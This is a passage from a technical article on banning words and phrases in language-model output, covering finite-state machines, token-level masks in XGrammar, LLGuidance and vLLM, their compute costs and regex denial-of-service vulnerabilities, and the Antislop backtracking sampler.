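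The easiest solution is often to change the pattern. Someone who wants to ban a stock construction such as "not just" followed shortly by "but" can specify a gap of at most 40 characters rather than an exact distance. This is closer to what they mean and needs far fewer states.

If the pattern can't change, the software can avoid building the whole deterministic machine, for example by simulating the nondeterministic one, which has only 23 states for the exact gap of 20. The software keeps a yes-or-no flag for each state and updates the flags after every character. According to Aho and Corasick, simulation takes time proportional to $rn$ for an expression of length $r$ and a text of length $n$, whereas the deterministic machine reads the text in time proportional to $n$ but can have on the order of $2^r$ states.

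Another way is to compute deterministic states on demand. The software begins with only the start state, then computes and stores each other state when the text first reaches it. A reply of 4,000 characters can pass through at most 4,001 of the two million states. The software also needs some states to test the tokens that the model might choose next, so the total can exceed 4,001.

*Derivatives* of regular expressions, which Brzozowski introduced in 1964, make it possible to compute states on demand even for complements and intersections. The derivative of an expression with respect to a character describes what may still follow once that character has appeared. For a ban on "nab", let $N = \Sigma^* \text{nab}\, \Sigma^*$, so that the permitted texts are $\neg N$, the complement of $N$. Reading the three letters in turn gives:

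| Text so far | What may still follow |
|---|---|
| nothing | $\neg N$ |
| "n" | $\neg(N \cup \text{ab}\,\Sigma^*)$ |
| "na" | $\neg(N \cup \text{b}\,\Sigma^*)$ |
| "nab" | $\neg(\Sigma^*)$, which is nothing at all: violation |

In the second row, the rest of the text must not contain "nab" and must not begin with "ab". If the character after "n" is "x", the added condition disappears and the expression is $\neg N$ again. Each distinct expression is one state of the machine. The derivative of a complement is the complement of the derivative, and the derivative of an intersection is the intersection of the derivatives, so the software can apply both operators without first building a complete deterministic machine.

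LLGuidance uses derivatives for its regular expressions, which should make the two planned operators easier to add. Derivatives let the software skip states that the text never comes near, but they don't reduce the number of states a pattern has. To detect dead ends, the software also has to check whether a complicated expression matches nothing, which can take a long time.

NCO, a method that Jin and Han published in May 2026, also matches banned patterns during generation. *Constrained Decoding for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* applies a simpler check to personal data. The check searches a rolling window of the latest text for patterns such as email addresses and credit card numbers, and masks tokens accordingly. A window is enough for credit card numbers because their length is limited, but the check may miss an email address that is too long to fit in the window.

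### Banning a phrase in only one part of the output

All the bans so far apply to the whole output. An operator often wants to ban a phrase in the model's own prose but allow it in a quotation, or ban it in only one field of a form. A grammar can do this because it divides the output into named parts, each with its own rules.

XGrammar has a setting for this purpose. As XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* explains, a request can describe the output as a tree of smaller formats. One of these, `any_text`, allows free text and takes a list of strings called `excludes` that the text may not contain. The following format bans the two example strings in a summary and allows them in the quotation after it:

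```json
{
  "type": "sequence",
  "elements": [
    {
      "type": "tag",
      "begin": "Summary:",
      "content": {"type": "any_text", "excludes": ["banana", "nab"]},
      "end": "Quotation:"
    },
    {"type": "any_text"}
  ]
}
```

The output has to begin with "Summary:", and the ban applies until "Quotation:" appears. According to XGrammar's *Advanced Topics of Structural Tag*, the compiler automatically adds the end string of the surrounding part to the list of exclusions, so the free text can't continue past it. The surrounding part then supplies the end string, so an excluded string can still appear in the output as a marker, but not inside the free text.

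Two other formats accept `excludes`. Both allow free text until a certain string appears and then require a structure, such as the arguments of a tool call. One of them, `dispatch`, uses the Aho-Corasick algorithm to look for many such strings at once.

Exclusions of this kind have several limits:

- The list takes fixed strings only. A ban on telephone numbers needs a regular expression or a grammar rule that describes the permitted text.
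- Each list covers a single part of the output. If one part ends in "ban" and the next begins with "ana", "banana" appears in the output although neither part contains it.
- A grammar accepts a text if any of its alternatives does. If one alternative excludes a phrase and another allows any text at the same position, the phrase can come through the second. XGrammar warns more generally that an overly broad grammar can make later constraints ineffective.
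- The separate setting `exclude_tokens` blocks token IDs, so it has the same weakness as vLLM's bad words. It suits special markers that are single tokens. XGrammar doesn't carry an end marker over from one level to the other. If a part of the output ends with a special token, the operator has to add any exclusions for string-level text inside it by hand.

For a pattern that `excludes` can't express, an operator can write the finite-state machine directly as a grammar, with one rule for each allowed state. XGrammar's *EBNF Grammar* describes a notation with fixed strings, sets of characters and recursion, and its syntax is compatible with that of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. A ban on "nab" needs three rules in this notation:

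```text
root ::= "" | "n" n1 | [^n] root
n1   ::= "" | "n" n1 | "a" n2 | [^na] root
n2   ::= "" | "n" n1 | [^nb] root
```

The rule `n1` applies after "n" and `n2` after "na". No alternative in `n2` accepts a "b", so the grammar can never complete "nab". The empty string in each rule allows the text to end there. A whole-word ban would omit the empty string from the rule that applies after the complete word. Software can generate such rules from any table of moves like the one for "banana" and "nab". The operator can then use them for a single field of a larger grammar.

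The same rules would work badly in LLGuidance. Each ends with a reference to another rule, and according to LLGuidance's documentation, this kind of recursion slows the parser and exceeds its limits after 100 to 1,000 repetitions. Every character here is a repetition, so the ban could fail within a few paragraphs. In LLGuidance, the permitted text should instead be a single regular expression, which the library processes separately from the recursive rules.

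## Applying the machine to a model's tokens and what that costs

The machine for "banana" and "nab" reads one character at a time, but a model emits whole tokens. A token can begin before a banned phrase, end partway through it or contain all of it. Before each draw, the software therefore needs the state that each token in the vocabulary would put the machine in. With more than 100,000 tokens, finding these states takes most of the computing time.

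### Testing a token from the current state

Suppose the text ends in "ban", so that the machine is in the state of that name. The software tests a token by feeding its characters to the machine from there:

| Token | States the machine passes through | Text after the token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ana | bana, banan, banana | banana | masked |
| ab | bana, nab | banab | masked |
| an | bana, banan | banan | allowed |
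| a | bana | bana | allowed |

From the start state, the software would allow all four tokens. After "ban", it blocks "ab" because the final "n" followed by "ab" spells "nab". The sampler may still draw "an", even though "banan" is one letter short of "banana", because a space or another harmless character can come next. The mask then blocks every token that begins with "a".

The software has to stop at the first violation instead of checking only the state at the end of the token. The token "anas" reaches a forbidden state at its third letter, but a program that went on to read the "s" as an ordinary character would end up in the start state and allow the token. Tokens that contain a whole banned string, such as "banana" or "unable", are rejected whatever state the machine is in.

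### Every way of splitting a banned word

The word "banana" has five gaps between its letters, and each may or may not be a token boundary. If the vocabulary contains all the pieces, the model can write the word as $2^5 = 32$ different token sequences. A ban on token sequences, such as vLLM's bad words, would have to list all 32. It would still miss "bananas" written as "ban" followed by "anas", because that contains none of the listed sequences.

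When a mask pushes a model into an unusual split, the text may still continue normally. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and Ahia, 2025) tested models on randomly split text across 20 benchmarks. Models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their original performance, and 90.8% when the text was split into single characters. Base models, which lack that training, treated the odd splits as misspellings, imitated them and then produced nonsense. The results suggest that a sentence can stay fluent after a model writes a banned word in an unusual split, but they don't show how often models do this, because the tests concern text that the models read.

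### A machine that reads tokens

In *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, Koo, Liu and He turn the character machine into one that reads tokens directly. They use a *finite-state transducer*, a finite-state machine that writes output as it reads. Theirs has one central state and, for each token in the vocabulary, a loop that reads the token and writes its characters. Tokens with the same beginning can share the first part of their loops, as in a trie.

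*Composition* feeds the transducer's output into the character machine, producing a single machine with tokens on its moves. In the example above, its state ban has moves to banan on "an" and to bana on "a", but none on "ana" or "ab". At each step, the software masks every token that has no move from the current state, then follows the move for the token drawn.

Koo, Liu and He prove that the two machines agree. If $x$ is any sequence of tokens and $D(x)$ is the text it spells, then

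$$A_{\text{token}}(x) = A_{\text{character}}(D(x))$$

where each $A$ is true if its machine accepts. The character machine for a ban accepts no text that contains a banned string, so the token machine accepts no token sequence that spells one, however the tokens divide it. A list of banned token sequences gives no such guarantee.

The equation also keeps permitted text available in every split that the vocabulary offers. Koo and colleagues show why this matters with a model that can call either foo(123) or bar(456). The two possible splits of foo(123) score 0.4 and 0.2, and those of bar(456) score 0.3 and 0.1, so foo(123) is the better output. But the splits that score 0.4 and 0.1 contain tokens like "o(1", which cross the boundary between a name and a bracket. A simpler system that forbids such tokens leaves foo(123) with 0.2 and bar(456) with 0.3, so it selects the wrong call.

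The same composition works for a pushdown automaton, so it also covers grammars. The grammar has to be deterministic. If it isn't, the system reports an error and the grammar's author has to rewrite it.

The proof assumes that the software has the correct spelling of every token, including spaces. But some tokenizers for Llama models drop the leading space when they decode a token on its own, and vLLM's code has a special case to put it back. Without that space, a ban on "nab" that requires a word boundary in front would miss " nab" after another word, because the machine would read the two words as one. Operators can test the table of spellings by joining the entries for a long token sequence and comparing the result with the tokenizer's decoding of the whole sequence.

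### Bytes, the end of the text and dead ends

Many tokens begin or end partway through a character. In UTF-8, the standard encoding of text, "é" takes two bytes, C3 and A9 in hexadecimal, and a token may contain only the first. The machine should therefore read bytes instead of characters. A machine that bans "café" has a state for "caf" plus the byte C3. In that state it blocks A9 but still allows A8, which completes an "è".

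Ignoring capitals is also harder with bytes. "É" is two bytes in UTF-8, C3 89, so the software can't convert it to lower case one byte at a time as it can with "B". It has to put the byte sequences for both "É" and "é" into the machine, or read the whole character before converting it.

Two token IDs can have the same spelling, as *GRID* points out, so the mask has to cover IDs rather than spellings. vLLM handles this with a table that lists all the IDs for each byte string.

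The token that ends the text has no spelling and needs a rule of its own. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) defines a mask that includes it. If $x$ is the text so far, $b(v)$ the bytes of token $v$ and $L$ the set of permitted texts, then the software allows $v$ under these conditions:

$$\begin{cases} x\,b(v)\,y \in L \text{ for at least one continuation } y, & \text{if } v \text{ is an ordinary token} \\ x \in L, & \text{if } v \text{ ends the text} \end{cases}$$

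When the banned phrases are "banana" and "nab", every allowed state is an accept state, so the end token is always available. The second condition blocks the end token right after "ion" if "ion" is banned as a whole word.

Other special tokens, such as the marker that opens a tool call, also lie outside the character machine, so an operator has to ban them by ID. If ordinary tokens can spell the same marker as plain text, the operator has to ban that string too. If the application lets the model emit special tokens that readers never see, the machine should stay in its current state when one appears. Otherwise the model could emit "ban", a hidden token and "ana", and readers would see the banned word "banana".

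The first condition allows a token only if some string $y$ can follow it to complete a permitted text. Generation can still reach a dead end, because $y$ may be a string that no sequence of tokens spells. Koo and colleagues give the example of a machine for hexadecimal numbers and a vocabulary that has only the digits 0 to 9. Software that builds the token machine in advance can avoid the problem by deleting every state from which no sequence of tokens leads to an accept state. Software that computes masks during generation may not detect a dead end until it reaches one.

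In such a state, the softmax would divide zero by zero, so the software should check for the state before sampling and either return an error or go back to an earlier point. Banning phrases alone rarely leads to such a state. In the machine for "banana" and "nab", for example, every state allows a space.

### Computing the mask

The simplest program runs every token in the vocabulary through the machine at every step. With 128,000 tokens averaging five characters, that takes up to 640,000 moves for each token of output, though the time per step doesn't grow with the text. Grammars can take much longer. For an Earley parser, a common method for general grammars, *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) gives the worst case as the size of the vocabulary times the cube of the text's length.

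Computing every mask in advance saves time during generation but uses more memory. At one bit per token, a mask for 128,000 tokens takes 16,000 bytes, so the masks for the 1,000-phrase machine, which has up to 20,001 states, take up to about 320 MB. Storing a token machine's moves takes much more memory, because under a ban nearly every token has a move from every state. At eight bytes per move, each state takes about 1 MB and the whole machine about 20 GB.

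Koo and colleagues met the same problem with patterns that match almost any character. They replaced the separate moves with one move that carries a precomputed mask, such as all tokens without a line break. This works better for free text than for a ban, because a ban needs a slightly different mask in each state.

For fixed strings, these differences are small. The software has to mask a token if it contains a banned string, or if it begins with the missing part of one that the text has already started. After "ban", the missing parts are "ana" for "banana" and "ab" for "nab". The software therefore needs one mask for the tokens that contain a banned string, plus a short list of missing parts for each state. If the vocabulary is sorted alphabetically, tokens with the same beginning are adjacent, so a binary search through 128,000 entries finds each group in about 17 comparisons.

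Because a ban allows nearly every token, the software can also work without a mask. It draws a token from the model's distribution and runs only that token through the machine. If the machine rejects the token, the software sets its probability to zero and draws again. Every allowed token has the same probability of being chosen as under a full mask. If the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.99, this takes about 1.01 draws on average.

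Guidance AI, the project that maintains LLGuidance, describes this loop but doesn't use it, because the next run of the model can't start until the loop ends. If the output must follow a strict format, the loop might go through almost the whole vocabulary. With a phrase ban, the loop is long only where many likely tokens fail at once.

#### Vocabulary tries and slices

LLGuidance instead stores the vocabulary as a trie of bytes and runs the machine along its branches. When the machine rejects a byte, LLGuidance skips every token on that branch. If the output has to be a whole number, for example, rejecting "a" also rules out "ab", "an", "and" and "ant". Processing each node of the trie takes about 13 clock cycles on a server processor.

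This works best when few tokens are allowed. A ban rejects so few tokens that the software has to visit almost the whole trie. Free text inside a JSON string has the same problem, and LLGuidance handles it with *slices*. A slice is a group of tokens that fit a simple pattern, such as up to ten characters with no quotation mark, backslash or control character. If the current rule allows every string that fits the pattern, the software adds the whole slice to the allowed tokens without walking through it.

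Guidance AI's figures cover about two million masks from JSON schemas, which specify the fields of a JSON document:

| Share of vocabulary allowed | Slices used | Share of masks | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2% | no | 44.6% | 28 µs |
| 2% to 85% | no | 1.1% | 576 µs |
| over 85% | no | 0.5% | 1,577 µs |
| over 85% | yes | 53.8% | 61 µs |

A mask takes about 50 microseconds on average, and LLGuidance needs about 2 milliseconds to start. A ban written as a complement would probably fall into the third row. The slice of strings up to ten characters includes "nab", so the rule doesn't allow the whole slice, and the software has to walk through it. Each mask would therefore probably take closer to 1.6 milliseconds than to 50 microseconds, unless the software reuses masks it has already computed.

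#### Precomputed masks

Outlines, the library that grew out of Willard and Louf's work, computes the masks for all states before generation. XGrammar computes only part of each mask in advance, because with a grammar the right mask can depend on the stack, and no program can list every possible stack. For each position in the grammar, XGrammar sorts the tokens into those that always pass, those that always fail and those that depend on the context. During generation, it has to check only the last group.

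According to Guidance AI, half of XGrammar's masks took under 8 microseconds. But preparation often took seconds and sometimes minutes, and a single mask could take tens or hundreds of milliseconds when the precomputed parts didn't fit the input.

### What the benchmarks measure

In 2024 tests by Koo and colleagues, an early version of Outlines took tens of seconds to compile a JSON constraint, while their own system took a few milliseconds. Those times are out of date, but they show how much compile time depends on the method. Both systems took so little time per output token that the difference hardly mattered.

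Later benchmarks mostly test JSON schemas, programming languages and tool calls. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) provides about 10,000 real schemas and compares six systems, including XGrammar, Outlines and Guidance. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) measured LLGuidance at 72 microseconds to 1.8 milliseconds per mask, depending on the grammar. The paper's own method parses only the current token and goes through the parser's stack once per step. That made it up to 700 times faster than the best competitor on programming languages and 30 times faster on JSON schemas.

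*Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) measures the time taken to restrict output to a fixed list of strings. With 10,000 names, LLGuidance compiled the list in 24 milliseconds and XGrammar in 239. LLGuidance then took 141 microseconds to compute each mask, XGrammar about 6, and the paper's precomputed trie 0.65. These figures are a poor guide to the speed of a ban, because a list of permitted strings allows only a few tokens at each step, while a ban allows almost all of them.

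The closest measurement to a ban list comes from Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*. They timed the Aho-Corasick matcher that detects the start of a structured format in free text. A ban needs the same machine, although it blocks the match instead of acting on it. Li and colleagues compared this built-in matcher with an ordinary grammar that has one rule per state, like the hand-written rules for "nab":

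| Strings | Total characters | States | Compile time, one rule per state | Compile time, built-in matcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 60 | 1.0 s | 0.19 s |
| 20 | 400 | 207 | 3.4 s | 0.49 s |
| 50 | 1,000 | 487 | 7.4 s | 0.87 s |
| 100 | 2,000 | 952 | 15.5 s | 2.0 s |

In the last row, the matcher takes about 2 milliseconds per state. If that rate held, 1,000 phrases of 20 characters would take around 20 to 40 seconds to compile, depending on how much their beginnings overlap. That is acceptable once, when a server starts, but not for every request. These times are also a reason to use XGrammar's `excludes` setting instead of generating a grammar for a long list of fixed strings.

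Li and colleagues also timed LLGuidance on tool-calling formats, which mix free text with structure. It took about 250 microseconds per token in one format and more than 1,000 in another, far above the 50 microseconds its developers report for JSON schemas. Each of these comparisons comes from people who built one of the competing systems, and none tests a ban list, so anyone planning capacity should time the list they will use on the model they will run.

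### Many requests at once

A server usually runs many requests through the model in a batch. Each request has its own text and state, so each needs its own mask. The processor can compute these masks while the graphics card computes the logits, since a mask depends only on the tokens already written. If the masks are ready before the logits, the ban adds almost no delay. Guidance AI puts the time available at 0.1 to 10 milliseconds, depending on the batch size, the number of processor cores and the speed of the model.

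At 1.6 milliseconds per mask, a batch of 128 requests needs about 200 milliseconds of processor time per step. Splitting the work evenly over 32 cores reduces this to about 6 milliseconds. A large model may take long enough to run that the masks are ready when it finishes, but a small, fast one may not. A single slow mask can also delay the whole batch, because the sampler needs all the masks before the next run of the model. vLLM's introduction to structured output describes an earlier version in which compiling one request's machine blocked every other request in the batch.

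Reusing masks avoids most of this computation. For a finite-state ban, two requests in the same state need the same mask. In ordinary text, the machine is usually in the start state or a few letters into some phrase, so a small number of masks can serve nearly every step. XGrammar-2 computes each state's mask when a text first reaches that state, then stores it for reuse. It also computes some of the slowest masks while the model is reading the prompt. On schemas from *JSONSchemaBench*, computing masks on demand cut preparation time from 5.0 seconds to 0.6 but raised the average time per mask from 46 to 722 microseconds. Sharing masks between grammars and compressing repeated structures then reduced preparation time to 5 milliseconds and the average time per mask to 126 microseconds.

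XGrammar-2's speed advantage over the older XGrammar grows with the number of requests the server handles at once. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B and tool-calling requests, XGrammar-2 produced 96 tokens per second against XGrammar's 83 when the server handled one request at a time, and 1,938 against 738 when it handled 128. XGrammar-2's total time per request stayed within 6% of the time taken without constraints.

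A server can reuse compiled grammars only if requests have something in common. When Li and colleagues gave each of 100 requests a different random set of tools, the server could not reuse any complete grammar. An operator that applies one ban list to all users compiles it once, but a service that lets every user send a list may have to compile each one.

A ban can save computation. Servers store the work they have done on a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt begins the same way. If a request forbids tool calls, deleting the tool descriptions changes the prompt, so the server must redo some of that work. *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)*, a manual page for NVIDIA's Dynamo serving software, describes leaving the descriptions in place and banning the markers that open a call instead. NVIDIA warns that the model can then produce awkward phrasing or fragments of tool calls.

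### Drafted tokens

With speculative decoding, the software needs a mask for each drafted position and one for the token that follows them. With four drafted tokens, a batch of 128 requests needs 640 masks per run, or about 10 MB at one bit per vocabulary token.

The machine also has to return to an earlier state when the main model rejects a draft. Suppose the text ends in "ban" and the draft is "an", "a" and "s". According to vLLM's documentation, its code for XGrammar feeds these to the machine until it rejects one. The machine accepts "an" and rejects "a", so vLLM keeps only "an" for the main model to check and returns the machine to its earlier state. A finite-state machine only needs a record of recent state numbers to go back. vLLM's code for Outlines keeps a history as long as the maximum number of drafted tokens.

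Koo and colleagues apply the same masks to both the drafting model and the main model. They warn that if only the drafting model were masked, the main model would reject more of the drafts and could pick a banned token as a replacement.

### Hostile patterns

A service that accepts patterns from users compiles untrusted input, and even a pattern as short as `a.{40}c` can require trillions of states. Exhausting a server with such a pattern is called a regular expression denial of service (ReDoS) attack.

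vLLM was open to this until version 0.24.0. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, it passed users' regular expressions to XGrammar or Outlines without a time limit. A single request with nested repetition, as in `(a+)+b`, could hang a worker process indefinitely. In the Outlines case, vLLM already rejected lookahead and some other features, but it didn't check how complex the pattern was. The US government's database lists the same weakness in vLLM's connection to a third library, LM Format Enforcer. NVD's *CVE-2026-73556 Detail* (2026) adds that the attacker didn't need to log in. Version 0.26.0 fixed it.

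The remedy is a timeout, which vLLM sets to five seconds by default. vLLM compiles the pattern in a separate thread and returns an error when the time is up, but Python can't force a running thread to stop. The compilation may therefore continue in the background, and a series of hostile requests could still occupy several processor cores. In vLLM's code for XGrammar, the timeout also covers only the setting for regular expressions, not those for grammars, JSON schemas and structural tags, so a service that accepts these from users needs further protection.

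Caching compiled grammars can also exhaust memory. Before version 0.1.18, XGrammar kept every compiled grammar in an unlimited cache, and NVD's *CVE-2025-32381 Detail* explains that an attacker could fill the server's memory by sending new grammars. vLLM now limits this cache to 512 MB by default, enough for roughly 1,000 JSON schemas. It keeps at most 128 entries in memory for Outlines. The optional disk cache has no limit, and vLLM leaves it off by default and warns against using it with untrusted clients.

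Other inputs crashed the software outright:

- An invalid regular expression brought down vLLM servers from version 0.8.0 until 0.9.0, as Red Hat's *Bug 2369476 (CVE-2025-48943)* (2025) records.
- Grammars with infinite recursion crashed XGrammar until version 0.1.21, according to GCVE's *GHSA-5CMR-4PX5-23PC* (2025).
- A rule with 30,000 nested brackets also crashed XGrammar, as reported in GCVE's *GHSA-7RGV-GQHR-FXG3* (2026).

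Size limits applied before compilation help against such inputs. In strict mode, NVIDIA's Dynamo limits tool schemas to 5,000 properties, 1,000 listed values and ten levels of nested objects below the top one.

A service that needs only phrase bans can accept fixed strings and refuse patterns. Limiting the list's length then also limits the machine's size. If the software builds a regular expression from these strings, it has to escape their special characters first. Otherwise, a user can submit `a.{40}c` as a phrase and the server will compile it as a pattern.

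## Letting a phrase appear, then going back to replace it

A mask acts only on the last token of a phrase, when most of the phrase is already in the text. If "voice barely above a whisper" is banned, the mask blocks "whisper" but leaves "voice barely above a", so the model may write "murmur" instead, producing a near-copy. Backtracking lets the full phrase appear, deletes it, and has the model choose again from where it began.

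### The procedure

The software works through these steps:

1. Draw a token as usual and save the probabilities it came from.
2. Search the text for a banned phrase that the new token completes.
3. If there is no match, return to step 1. If there is one, find the token that contains the first character of the phrase, and delete that token and everything after it.
4. Lower the probability of the first deleted token in the saved probabilities for its position.
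5. Draw again from the altered probabilities and return to step 2.

Suppose "catatonic" is on the list and the model has written "She sat there, almost", followed by the tokens "cat" and "atonic". Backtracking deletes both tokens, lowers the probability of "cat" after "almost", and lets the model choose another word, such as "motionless". A mask that blocked only the last token would leave the sentence stuck at "almost cat". Because the software searches the text rather than the tokens, it also catches "catatonic" when the model splits it into tokens in an unusual way.

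The penalty on "cat" applies only at this position. It also makes "caterpillar" less likely there, but the model can use both words freely in the rest of the text, which a fixed logit bias would prevent. Going back to the first token of the phrase usually gives readable text, though it doesn't in general reproduce the target distribution.

Backtracking also removes the main drawback of whole-word bans, which is that the mask makes the model add letters to a finished word. With backtracking, the software waits for the next character and deletes the whole word if that character is a space. If the model continues the word into a longer, harmless one, as when "sex" becomes "sextant", the software keeps it. The Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues checked complete words this way.

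Backtracking's advantage over masking grows with the length of the pattern. In "It wasn't a house. It was a tomb", the first sentence is acceptable until the second completes the pattern. A mask could change only the end of the second sentence, whereas backtracking can rewrite both. Paech and colleagues banned such constructions with regular expressions that allow up to 120 characters in the middle. The small model Qwen3-4B had used them often, and the ban reduced their number to zero.

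Those expressions contain dozens of negative lookaheads, which some grammar engines reject. They work here because an ordinary search program runs them over existing text. The search can still be slow because each check covers the full text, and the project's configuration file contains a warning about badly optimized patterns.

### How the Antislop sampler lowers the probability

Paech and colleagues use "slop" for the words and phrases that models repeat far more often than people do. They compared 67 models with human writing, and "flickered" was among the most overused words in 98.5% of them. One Mistral model produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times in its responses to 96 writing prompts. Their Antislop sampler uses backtracking against such phrases and has a setting for the strength of the ban, $s$, between 0 and 1. After a match, it changes the probability of the phrase's first token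 to

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

The probability is unchanged at $s = 0$ and falls by a factor of ten billion at $s = 1$. The formula has the same effect as a logit bias of about $-23s$ at that one position. A strength of 0.2 corresponds to a bias of −4.6, and a strength of 0.4 to −9.2.

The sampler then applies a *min-p* filter, which drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the highest token probability. With min-p at 0.1, a token must be at least a tenth as likely as the most likely token. The filter keeps the sampler from replacing a stock phrase with nonsense when the model has no sensible alternative.

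If the sampler draws the same token again and the phrase reappears, it leaves the phrase in place and ignores that occurrence in later checks. This prevents an endless loop and lets the model use a banned word when the context calls for it.

An example from the paper shows how. A user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, with "tapestry" on the ban list and min-p at 0.1. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely token, "Mural", 0.0005. The paper works through a strength of 0.2, and the same arithmetic gives a different result at 0.4:

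| | Before the ban | $s = 0.2$ | $s = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Tapestry", before rescaling | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.000099 |
| Probability of "Mural", before rescaling | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Min-p cut-off | 0.099 | 0.00099 | 0.00005 |
| Tokens that pass | "Tapestry" | "Tapestry" | both, and perhaps others |
| Chance of drawing "Tapestry" | 100% | 100% | 17% at most |

At 0.2, "Tapestry" is still about 20 times as likely as "Mural", so the filter removes "Mural" and the essay stays about tapestries. At 0.4, "Mural" is more likely, and the sampler will probably write about murals instead.

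The same strength of 0.2 can remove the word from a text that doesn't need it. Suppose that after "a rich" in a story, "tapestry" has a probability of 0.7 and "mix" has 0.1. The penalty lowers "tapestry" to 0.007, which is below the new cut-off of 0.01, so the filter drops it.

What matters is the ratio between the best alternative and the banned token before the penalty. With min-p at 0.1, the two strengths compare as follows:

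| Strength | Banned token is the only candidate if the ratio is below | Filter drops the banned token if the ratio is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Between the two limits, the result depends on chance. A soft ban therefore lets some phrases through even where the model had an alternative.

Paech and colleagues tested whether the sampler could distinguish the two situations. In ordinary writing, a strength of 0.4 suppressed about 90% of the banned patterns. When they asked for a 500-word story that used a given banned phrase exactly three times, the sampler allowed the phrase in full at the same strength. This is compatible with the failure in the table, since a model repeating an exact phrase can assign the next token a probability well above 99%. An operator who wants to permit a subject even when the prompt doesn't explicitly request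 the word may need a lower strength.

The paper describes a strength of 1 as effectively a hard ban, but the sampler still leaves a banned phrase in place when no alternative passes its filters and `generation_force_backtrack` is off, as it is in the published configuration for Gemma. With the setting on, the sampler switches off temperature, min-p, top-p and top-k in turn until it finds a replacement or runs out of candidates. An operator who needs a hard ban should turn the setting on and still search the finished output for violations.

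### The comparison with token banning

Paech and colleagues tested the sampler against a logit bias of −100 on Google's Gemma-3-12B. They used lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns common in the model's own output, and generated 1,000 pieces of creative writing for each condition. The shortest list has 1,000 single words, 500 two-word patterns and 500 three-word patterns. These patterns ignore small words such as "a" and "the".

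| | Antislop sampler | Token banning |
|---|---|---|
| Banned patterns suppressed | 100% | not the main problem |
| Writing quality | slightly above the model without a ban | far below it, falling to 28 out of 100 at 8,000 patterns |
| Typical damage | none that the grading detected | repetition, misspellings, incoherent text |

Without a ban, the model scored 67.8 on the same scale. Paech and colleagues call token banning unusable even at 2,000 patterns. A second test with 96 prompts from another collection gave similar results, though with more uncertainty because it was smaller.

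The quality scores come from OpenAI's GPT-5, which graded each text for spelling and grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. GPT-5 can be trusted to notice the collapse under token banning, since misspellings and loops are easy to see. The sampler's slight gain is weaker evidence, because the grading instructions don't cover whether the prose sounds less formulaic, and a human reader might judge that differently from a model. Paech and colleagues call for repeating the test with human raters.

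Token banning is also a weak baseline, because it blocks the first token of each banned sequence everywhere. The experiment didn't test a mask on the last token, as in vLLM's bad words, or a mask from a finite-state machine, both of which leave far more of the vocabulary available. The results therefore favor backtracking over a long list of fixed penalties, but they don't show whether it beats a mask that tracks partial matches.

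### What the repeated work costs

The sampler reduced the server's token generation speed by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues measured this with vLLM on a single NVIDIA H100 graphics card. They regard the figures as worst cases because few applications need such long lists.

Most of the slowdown comes from tokens that the software generates and then deletes, which can happen hundreds of times in one text. The sooner the software detects a banned phrase, the fewer runs of the model it wastes. If it checks after every token, a three-token phrase wastes two runs, because the probabilities for the first token are still in memory and the software can draw a replacement from them without another run. A banned one-token word wastes no runs, unless the software has to wait for the character after the word.

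The vLLM version requests text through the server's API in chunks, which are 20 tokens long in the published configuration. It searches for banned phrases only when a chunk is complete. If a phrase can begin anywhere in a chunk, it deletes about ten tokens on average, however short the phrase is.

The difference affects the generation ratio, which is the number of model evaluations divided by the number of tokens in the final output. Suppose the sampler goes back 100 times while generating a 1,000-token text, each time to replace a three-token phrase. Checking after every token adds 200 evaluations, for a ratio of 1.2. Checking after every 20 tokens adds about 1,000, for a ratio of about 2. Paech and colleagues expect that building the sampler into vLLM itself would make it faster.

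How often the model has to go back depends more on how often it produces the listed phrases than on the length of the list. A few dozen phrases that the model uses in every paragraph can slow it considerably, while thousands that it never uses add only search time. An operator can estimate the slowdown by generating some text without the ban and counting the matches, though replacements may contain more banned phrases.

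Each time the sampler backtracks, it also records the rejected token and its plausible alternatives. A pipeline called Auto-Antislop uses these records to fine-tune the model so that it needs no backtracking.

### Tools that ban strings

Backtracking is common in programs for running models at home, where users write long stories and soon notice repeated phrases. ExLlamaV2, a library for consumer graphics cards, takes a list called `banned_strings`. An example in its documentation bans "make it drink" after the prompt "You can lead a horse to water". A variant of llama.cpp called ik_llama.cpp, built for faster generation on ordinary processors, can ban strings in all completions.

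KoboldCpp, another local program, added phrase banning by backtracking in version 1.76, in October 2024. That version accepts up to 48 phrases and matches them regardless of capitalization. A single setting controls both this feature and the older token ban, which is convenient but makes the two easy to confuse.

That confusion can do damage. Sukino, who maintains a public list of stock phrases for such programs, warns that many other programs and online services can ban only individual tokens, and that pasting the list into one of them "will break the model". A quick test is to ban a two-word phrase and ask for a text that needs both words separately. If either word disappears, the program is banning tokens.

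An application can also implement backtracking outside the server that runs the model, as the vLLM version of Antislop does. The server then has to return the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position and be able to continue a partly written reply. Antislop's published configuration requests the top 20 tokens, so if none is acceptable, the sampler needs another request to consider less likely ones.

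### Holding back text during streaming

Many applications stream a reply, showing each piece of text as soon as the model generates it. Backtracking makes this harder, because the software can't delete words that a reader has already seen. It has to hold back any text that could still become a banned phrase.

The simplest solution is a fixed delay. KoboldCpp delays the stream in proportion to the length of the longest banned phrase, so a single long phrase makes every reply start later. After that, text arrives at the usual pace, except for pauses when the program goes back to replace a phrase.

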